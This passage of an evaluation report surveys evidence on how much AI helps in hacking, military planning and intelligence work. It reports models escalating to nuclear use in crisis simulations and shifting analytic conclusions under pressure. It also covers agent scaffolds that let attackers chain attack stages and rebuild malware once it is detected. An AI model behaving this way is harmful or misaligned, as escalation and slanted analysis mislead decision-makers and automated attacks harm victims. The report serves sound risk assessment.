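The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

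Several differences could explain why this study found so much more uplift than RAND's. Its participants used an agent that could run commands, the model was a year newer, and Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work. They also gave credit for partial progress, whereas RAND's main result depended on completing a whole chain.

Hacking contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event on the training platform Hack The Box, in which 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams. This fits the idea that weaker hackers gain more from AI.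 But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI-assisted teams may have differed in other ways.

### Why tests without people have taken over

Human trials are too slow for the decisions they should inform. RAND's trial began in September 2025 and its results came out the following May. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February, the best models would by then have been able to complete hacking tasks more than three times as long. Irregular usually gets two or three days before a release, which is too little time to recruit and observe 157 people.

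Autonomous tests also seem a more reasonable substitute as models improve. If an agent can complete an attack from a one-line request, a novice who can install it should succeed almost as often as the agent does. Testers can then estimate uplift by subtracting the novice's success rate without a model from the agent's success rate. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt.

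This estimate can be too low when a person and a model work well together. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the model on its own scored higher than the average assisted person, but it did not get into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 assisted people did. The researchers ran it only once, so it might have got in on another attempt. The estimate can also be too high, because a real attacker has to choose a target, avoid detection and profit from the attack, and a benchmark may involve none of this.

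Autonomous tests also miss effects on people's behaviour. In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A model that turns curious people into persistent attackers would increase the number of attacks.

### What attackers have done with models

Real attacks show what criminals and states do with models, but they have no control group. The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. According to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), the targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers.

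Anthropic's later analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the hackers used about as many techniques as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk. The campaign was unusual because the hackers had built software around Claude that let it link the stages of an attack and decide what to try next. People still set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

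Some security specialists were sceptical of the report. The security blog mbgsec (2025), for example, objected that Anthropic seemed to regard anyone who got around its content policy as a malicious actor, and dismissed the company's safeguards as "a nuisance at best". This is more a complaint about Anthropic's attitude than evidence that the campaign did not happen.

There are stronger reasons for caution. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the hackers used Claude, yet it inferred that other companies' models probably showed the same pattern. Its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work also does not measure uplift. A skilled state team might have broken into the same few organisations with its usual tools, but more slowly or with more staff.

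Later reports make it harder to dismiss the general trend:

- In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score.
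- In September Google reported that a criminal had used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* puts the haul at thousands of credentials.
- In November Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Their tools worked quickly but left a lot of evidence behind, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

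Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware. In another case, criminals stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

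Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, and argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert judgement about what would have happened without AI. It is plausible for the criminals, who would previously have needed much more labour. Russian intelligence already had skilled people, so it probably gained mostly speed.

Speed can still matter a great deal to states. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the harm from AI-assisted attacks by separating the number of extra attempts from their chance of success. It assumes that a model like Claude Mythos Preview gives little help to state-level operations, which depend on rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. The Russian case suggests that this assumption may underestimate that help, because automatically rebuilding malware helps with stealth, and the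 group did it with weaker models than Mythos.

Guru and colleagues analysed a larger Anthropic dataset of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The proportion rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this increase, and the dataset includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Only 6.5% of these users had a model help them move between computers inside a network, a central part of the attacks that cyber ranges simulate.

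Public government assessments, such as the NCSC's November warning about AI-assisted attacks, don't establish how much AI helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely provide enough evidence to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. The reports also give an incomplete picture of which models attackers use, because a developer can monitor its own service but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

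### Open-weight models as the baseline

For many attackers, the best alternative to a closed model is now an open-weight one. In the invented example, the novice succeeded 5% of the time without the closed model and 45% with it. If an open-weight model would have raised the novice's success rate to 35%, the closed model's uplift is only 10 percentage points.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from single-skill tasks and the seven-month figure from AISI's cyber ranges, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the range evidence weaker because it has fewer ranges than tasks. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since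 it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Open-weight models were cheaper too. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus. The extra attempts would not help much if the model got stuck at the same step every time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than even Claude Sonnet 4.5.

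If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would have appeared between August and November 2026. One as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would follow between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in closed models.

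Withholding a model therefore mostly gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI calls this "preparation time". Four months is valuable to a company that uses the time to find and repair its flaws, as Anthropic intended when it shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It is much less useful to an organisation that has no access to the model or won't install the repairs.

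Withholding a model might also lengthen the lag, because fewer developers could train weaker models on its outputs, a process called distillation. Anthropic found one illicit case of distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months withholding would add to the lag.

Once an open-weight model also gives the novice a 45% success rate, the closed model's uplift over it is zero, but the novice is still nine times as likely to succeed as before either model existed. Several developers could each truthfully claim to add little to the danger while the total kept growing. Marginal uplift is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release one more model, but it is a poor measure of how worried defenders should be.

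### Whether defenders gain as much

The argument for defenders is that they can use the same models as attackers, often with better access. They have their own source code, can test their systems without fear of being caught, and can protect every user by fixing a flaw once. Google uses AI agents to find and repair flaws.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step route to other users' data on AISI's own research platform for under £150. Routine review would probably have missed this route. The whole project used less than £1,000 of model compute.

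The larger burden was on people's time, because the models' reviews of source code produced many alarming reports and experienced engineers had to work out which ones were real. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a human study of reverse engineering, likewise found that AI was least useful for detecting vulnerabilities, because false alarms harmed trust and performance. AI was much better at helping novices understand unfamiliar code.

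*Tipping the Scales* (2025) raises the concern that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. AISI's low bill suggests that model prices won't be the main obstacle for most organisations. A shortage of engineers to check and fix the flaws the models find seems a more serious obstacle.

The strongest argument against the defenders' case is that patches arrive slowly. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning disclosed flaws into working attacks, and thinks AI may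 be helping them analyse the patches.

One case shows how a defensive discovery can help attackers. An autonomous agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups doing so within seven days. Without the agent, the flaw might have stayed hidden for longer, or an attacker might have found it first and kept it secret. The discovery helped customers who installed the fix within those four days but exposed the rest to attack.

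Installing patches faster is only a partial solution. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers begin exploiting a flaw a week before its patch exists. Most new attacks could still use flaws that already have patches, because a few flaws exploited months before their patches can pull the average below zero. Quick updates don't protect against flaws that have no patch yet, so defenders have to find those flaws before attackers do.

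The evidence so far suggests that AI gives defenders an advantage in finding flaws in systems they control, and attackers an advantage whenever a fix is public but not yet installed. The balance will probably vary a lot between products. A browser that updates itself can get the fix within days, but many office routers may still be running the flawed software when open-weight models catch up.

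## How military planning ability is tested

A military planning staff turns a mission from a higher headquarters into orders that units can carry out. Under US joint doctrine, the work has four main parts:

- In mission analysis, the staff reads the order, the intelligence and the list of available forces, and works out what the force must do, what limits it and what the commander still needs to know.
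- The staff then drafts several courses of action.
- It wargames each course of action by playing through the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and recommends one to the commander.
- Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes detailed orders for the units involved.

Public tests of AI models have mostly covered mission analysis and the drafting of courses of action. Few have examined whether a model can wargame a plan against an enemy who adapts, or write orders that units could follow. Researchers have also had models play national leaders in simulated crises, though politicians and senior commanders make those decisions more than planning staffs do.

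### Reading the mission

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures don't match. The model has to turn the documents into a brief of at most 3,000 words.

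The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. In one scenario, US forces must protect civilians in Cuba while their planners prepare for a possible change of regime. A good brief should recognise the tension between the two tasks and the need to keep them apart. An AI judge checks each brief against the list. A brief earns two, five or nine points for each requirement it meets, depending on importance, and loses five or nine for each listed mistake:

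score = (points earned − penalties) / points available

For example, a brief that earned 350 of 600 available points and made mistakes worth 28 would score 0.54.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.57. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51, and the weakest of the 16 main models scored 0.30. With only ten scenarios, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the test can separate the best models from the worst but not models ranked next to each other.

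The models were much better at repeating information in the documents than at working out its implications. They met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that needed a judgement not stated in any document. They did well on constraints (72%) and badly on the information a commander would need for later decisions (31%).

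At least 60% of the failures were plain omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". A hurried reader could miss such a gap because nothing in the phrase is false. The briefs also contained about four of the listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of these mistakes but ranked fifth on coverage, so which model suits a staff best depends partly on whether it worries more about omissions or mistakes.

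It is hard to say whether 62% is good, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a brief would take a planning team a week or more. The word limit lowered the models' scores, and GPT-6 Astra's rose by 0.08 without it. The grading standard is also somewhat uncertain. When four qualified planners graded the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26 of them. The AI judge agreed with the majority on 78% of the rest, and it agreed with individual planners about as well as they agreed with each other.

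Refusals affected only Claude Fable 5.1. A content filter cut off all of its briefs on one scenario and four of its five on another. The benchmark graded the incomplete briefs as they were, which is appropriate for deciding whether to adopt a model. Fable 5.1's score without those nine briefs is more relevant to assessing how dangerous it is. That score is 0.51, level with Claude Opus 5.

### Drafting courses of action

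Early work showed that language models could draft military plans in seconds. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave versions of GPT-4 excerpts of military doctrine and asked for a plan to cross a river and seize an objective in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. With human feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average and lost more of its own units.

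The human had the advantage of steering units throughout the battle, while the model gave one set of commands at the start. But the feedback to the model specified which enemy units to attack, so some of the tactical thinking in its best plans came from people.

The US Air Force has since tried AI tools with serving personnel in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). An officer quoted in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) credited the first trial with faster and better decisions. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) gives speed figures for the first two trials, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports results for the third.

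| Trial | People | AI tools | Quality of the AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | No figures | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Not all workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Up to 90% faster | 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH 2, the tools wrote plans for striking a set of targets about 400 times faster than people did, but some of the plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so they are harder for staff to catch. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools. According to Air University, the tools were about as accurate as people overall. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and one adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

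Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander could read that many, so the time needed to check a plan soon matters more than the time needed to write it. Suppose an officer takes five minutes to check each plan and catches every error. If 70% of the plans are sound, the officer will need about seven minutes on average to find a good one, whether the tool took 8 seconds or 80 seconds to write them.

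DASH 3 seems to show that this problem is shrinking, since the best tool beat the human planners on both speed and quality. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but also had to handle problems such as electronic warfare and a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had first reorganised all the data so its software could use it.

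The 97% is also the result for the best of seven teams' tools, and the Air Force has not published an average. DASH 3 did not fully simulate the weather, which a general had given as the example of what went wrong in DASH 2. Organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Some of the improvement between the trials could therefore have come from the change in problems.

None of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model of how to produce a plan. The Air Force has not named the companies or said which models their tools used, so the trials are only indirect evidence about frontier models.

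*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine named models, including frontier models of the time, on 136 anonymised situations from conflicts since 1945. It scored their plans from 0 to 1 for choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the force. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country, 0.80 in cities and 0.76 where one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Three small models that can run on a laptop mostly scored below 0.25.

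The benchmark also measures how often the plans comply with the laws of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied. The small models complied in 31% to 39% and sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. When Li and colleagues compressed one of these models to run faster, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A force that wants AI on a vehicle with no reliable connection might have to use a compressed model like this one, so results for the best models are a poor guide to how its soldiers' AI would perform.

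The scoring has some weaknesses. Experts in military law wrote the checklists, including those for tactics, and three AI models applied them. All three judges were also among the models tested, and they ranked first, second and fourth. They may have ranked highly because they are better models, but MA-Bench is more convincing on this point because it measured whether each judge favoured models from its own developer and found almost no effect.

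### Why plans are hard to score without a war

The success of a military plan depends on what the enemy does, how well the units carry it out, and luck, so the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the plan was sound. Planning tests therefore have no equivalent of the flag that proves success in a hacking test. Even a real war tests only the plan that the commander chose, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out.

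Testers therefore measure something else that they hope correlates with success. MA-Bench uses checklists, which can show that a brief left out something important but not that a force following it would win. The DASH trials assessed whether plans were viable, a lower standard than being good. A tool could produce 97 dull but workable plans out of 100 and miss the clever one that an experienced officer would have found.

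Simulations produce a winner, but the result depends on the rules. In the StarCraft scenario, the enemy ground forces moved to fixed positions and waited. A plan that beat them might have failed against an enemy that kept moving. The score gave ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and took away ten for each friendly unit lost, so losing one unit to destroy another left the score unchanged. A commander with few soldiers left would not consider that an even trade.

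Tests based on past battles are more realistic, but a model's training data may describe those battles. Li and colleagues changed the names and discarded situations that the models seemed to have memorized. Their more rigorous memorization test needed internal data that only open models provide, so they used a weaker test for closed models.

### Judgement in a crisis

Other studies test whether models would make wise decisions about war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models of the time. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for peace-making to 60 for a nuclear strike.

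All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and none clearly moved towards peace later. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26, and 0.2% of its actions were nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, did worst, with nuclear strikes making up about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that their wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

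Without a comparison to people playing the same game, it is unclear whether the models were unusually aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison later in 2024. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes their results, reporting that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

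*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used short questions instead of a long game. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, wrote 400 scenarios and varied the countries to produce over 66,000 questions. The benchmark measures preferences, so its questions have no correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often gave less aggressive advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An analyst who asked a model to predict China's next move could therefore get a misleadingly mild answer.

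Scale AI also helped create MA-Bench, and Rivera and colleagues list it among the companies developing military decision systems for the US government. It therefore has a commercial interest in this kind of software, although the models did not perform well on either benchmark.

Payne's own study used newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one action and take another. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

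| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, if both sides of its game against itself count, so 14% in the last column means two cases and 7% means one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into the maximum one. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately.

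No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. It is hard to know whether the lack of concessions comes from the models' training or from the game, which had winners and losers and assigned the leaders' characters in advance. People might also concede less in a game than they would with real cities at stake.

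Results depended heavily on the type of scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. A tester who had used only open-ended scenarios would have called it cautious. Payne notes that the two types of scenario also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the results.

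### From test results to uplift

A model's tendency to escalate is separate from its uplift, which is how much it increases what a force can do. A model that recommends a nuclear strike in a border dispute is dangerous to rely on, but its advice gives the army no new ability. A cautious model that is very good at organising supplies could do much more to help an invasion succeed.

The tendency to escalate is also fairly easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' study with a small open-weight model. Making the model's answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

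Their results don't fully support that conclusion. They tested one small model and ran only ten simulations for each version of the experiment. Nuclear strikes disappeared when the model had to think about de-escalation, but even if strikes happened in one simulation out of 20 on average, a set of ten would contain none about 60% of the time. The study is better evidence that a model's aggression depends on its instructions, so a government that wanted a more aggressive adviser could probably get one by changing the instructions.

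Scores for mission analysis come closer to measuring uplift, but they don't include a comparison with what a staff could do unaided. MA-Bench also did not measure how using a model's draft would affect an experienced staff or a militia with no trained planners. The staff might save days by starting from the draft, or it might trust the draft and overlook what is missing. The militia would probably gain more.

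The DASH trials come closest to measuring uplift because they included people doing the same task as the AI. But the published figures mostly compare people with the AI, rather than people who have its help with people who don't. One officer in DASH 3 told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that people and AI together would do better than either alone.

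Faster drafting also has a limited effect on the whole operation. If drafting takes a tenth of a staff's planning time, a tool that does it instantly can save at most that tenth. The force gains only if its aircraft, fuel and crews are ready to move sooner. The time saved could be decisive in air defence, where minutes matter, but is probably much less important for an invasion that takes months to supply.

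### Maven and the Minab strike

Real wars provide evidence that armed forces use AI, but not necessarily that it improves their plans. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues described Project Maven as the Pentagon's most prominent AI tool, designed to analyse drone footage and pick out possible targets. The United States used a version of Maven from the software company Palantir in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

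That is more than one target every 90 seconds. It suggests that AI can greatly speed up choosing targets, but there is no baseline to compare it with. A large air force with a list prepared over many years could also strike a great many targets on the first day. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Accounts of AI's role conflict. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic has fought the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and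 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These explanations are partly compatible. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old record that nobody checks, especially when people are approving targets quickly. A test that supplies accurate, current information would not detect this problem. MA-Bench comes closer to doing so because its documents include doubtful reports. On the part of the brief that states known facts, models made the listed mistakes 44% of the time. This shows that a model's summary can make uncertain information look settled, though it doesn't show what happened at Minab.

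### Official tests

The US military has been testing language models for planning since at least July 2023. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from that month that the Defense Department was evaluating five models in a simulated conflict. An Air Force colonel on the testing team said the military could deploy a model "in the very near term".

The DASH series has continued since 2025. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The organisers collected data on the crew's workload and tested government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run in one environment. They want any tool that passes the trial to be used next on classified networks. Edwards gives no figures for the quality of the plans, so it is unclear whether the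 97% from DASH 3 was repeated on new problems.

More testing is likely because of the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11. It calls for standard test methods and plans for an AI test range, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). It also brings testing inside the national security agencies, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum provides for a classified annex. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a model's errors would also help an enemy.

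Less of this secrecy seems necessary for DASH, whose third trial used invented data at an unclassified site. The Air Force could probably publish the number of plans it assessed, who judged them and the average tool's performance without revealing anything about its real plans. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the best result reflects a general ability or one well-prepared tool on a favourable set of problems.

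## How intelligence abilities are tested

Military planners depend on intelligence services for much of what they know about an enemy. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A minister can't sit in on a rival government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so a service collects and interprets the information.

Intelligence work has four stages. Collection means gathering information from human sources, satellites, intercepted messages and public material. Processing means translating and sorting it, analysis means working out what it implies, and reporting means telling the people who need to know. Some services also run influence operations, which are covert efforts to change what people believe or do.

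| Activity | What a model could add | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Search public sources, locate photographs, identify the people behind anonymous accounts | Several for photographs and accounts; apparently none for recruiting human sources |
| Processing | Translate and sort more material than a staff could read | Some for sorting security reports; apparently none for translation under intelligence conditions |
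| Analysis | Suggest explanations, forecast events | Good ones for forecasting; indirect ones for explanations |
| Reporting | Draft reports and check them against standards | One with expert criteria; apparently none that scores models against the US standards |
| Influence operations | Write messages and hold many conversations at once | Large experiments on persuasion |

Hacking is also a way to collect intelligence, and the cyber tests cover it. Most of the other tests come from researchers studying privacy, forecasting or politics, so their results need some interpretation before they apply to intelligence work.

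### Locating photographs and identifying people

Working out where a photograph was taken can reveal a convoy's route or a dissident's home. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images like those on social media, perhaps because people tend to photograph recognisable places. Newer models can probably do better.

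*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model located privacy-sensitive images far more accurately than non-experts. This suggests that the model would help a stalker a lot, but would be less useful to an agency that already employs imagery specialists.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study of identification, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the identifying details and asked an AI agent to work out who each person was. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly gave no answer.

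Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours. If an investigator needed three hours per person, the whole set would take about 25 weeks of full-time work. The agent's total cost was at most $1,352. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues it used, so the gain is mainly in cost.

In a second experiment, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 forum users. When they set the system to be right in 99% of its guesses, it found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. At the same standard, it found only 2.8% when it had to link accounts through their discussions of films. People who reveal more are much easier to find. When the system had to be right in 90% of its guesses, it linked 3% of users who had mentioned one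 film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since most participants had made no secret of who they were. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to apply better to them, but even a low rate can be a serious problem in a large search. Suppose a service checks 10,000 accounts, but only 1,000 belong to people the agent could identify. If it still identifies 67% of those and names the wrong person for 7.4% of all accounts, it will produce 670 correct names and 740 false ones, so more than half of the names will be wrong.

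### Translating and sorting large volumes of text

The CIA tested about 300 AI projects in 2025, including some on translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency hasn't published scores for them. Ordinary translation benchmarks are a limited substitute because they mostly don't measure whether a model would catch a veiled threat in a noisy recording full of slang.

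The evidence on sorting is better. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of analysts who study hacking groups from public sources. These analysts pick out the reports that matter, search for more information and then draft their own report. Experts annotated the benchmark, which scores models on what an analyst would need to know, such as who was responsible and how confident a reader should be.

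*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the models were adequate at initial sorting but got worse at each later stage. None drafted an acceptable report when an attack was hard to attribute. The review also cites a separate sorting result with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines missed items and false alarms, so if the two were equally common, a model with that score would find 94 of 100 important reports and add six irrelevant ones. An agency might accept this error rate for routine news but not for warnings of an attack.

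The poor drafting results are weak evidence about current models. The study included GPT-4-class models, which are now old, and didn't test agents that can search and check their own work.

### Explaining incomplete evidence

Analysts often have to decide which explanations are worth investigating before they have enough evidence to choose between them. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this skill. It used 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations, with the experts' conclusions removed, and asked the models for explanations and ways to support or check them. An AI judge then compared the answers in pairs.

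Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each won about 71% of their comparisons, while the reference answers, which the researchers had derived from the experts' reports, won 58%. On accident investigations, probably the closest of the six fields to intelligence work, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the reference answers.

This doesn't quite mean that the models beat the experts, because an AI system had extracted the reference answers from reports that the experts wrote for another purpose. An AI judge may also favour the way models write, although its rankings agreed well with those of human experts. The cases also lack a central difficulty of intelligence work, since a broken machine doesn't plant false clues as a hostile service might.

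Models may also be too willing to give the answer that someone wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular answer. An agency that chose its model by benchmark score could therefore end up with one that changes its assessments to suit a minister.

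### Forecasting against people

Forecasting is the easiest part of analysis to score, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, though the margin could easily be luck.

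The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute compares them with newer AI forecasts using a statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the criticism is fair.

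It also suggests that AI systems may copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had received. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus (2026) found that none, including the superforecaster median, had demonstrably beaten the market price. The market questions are therefore a poor test of independent judgement for both people and machines. An intelligence service could rarely copy a price, because few markets cover the questions governments ask in secret.

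Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
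|---|---|
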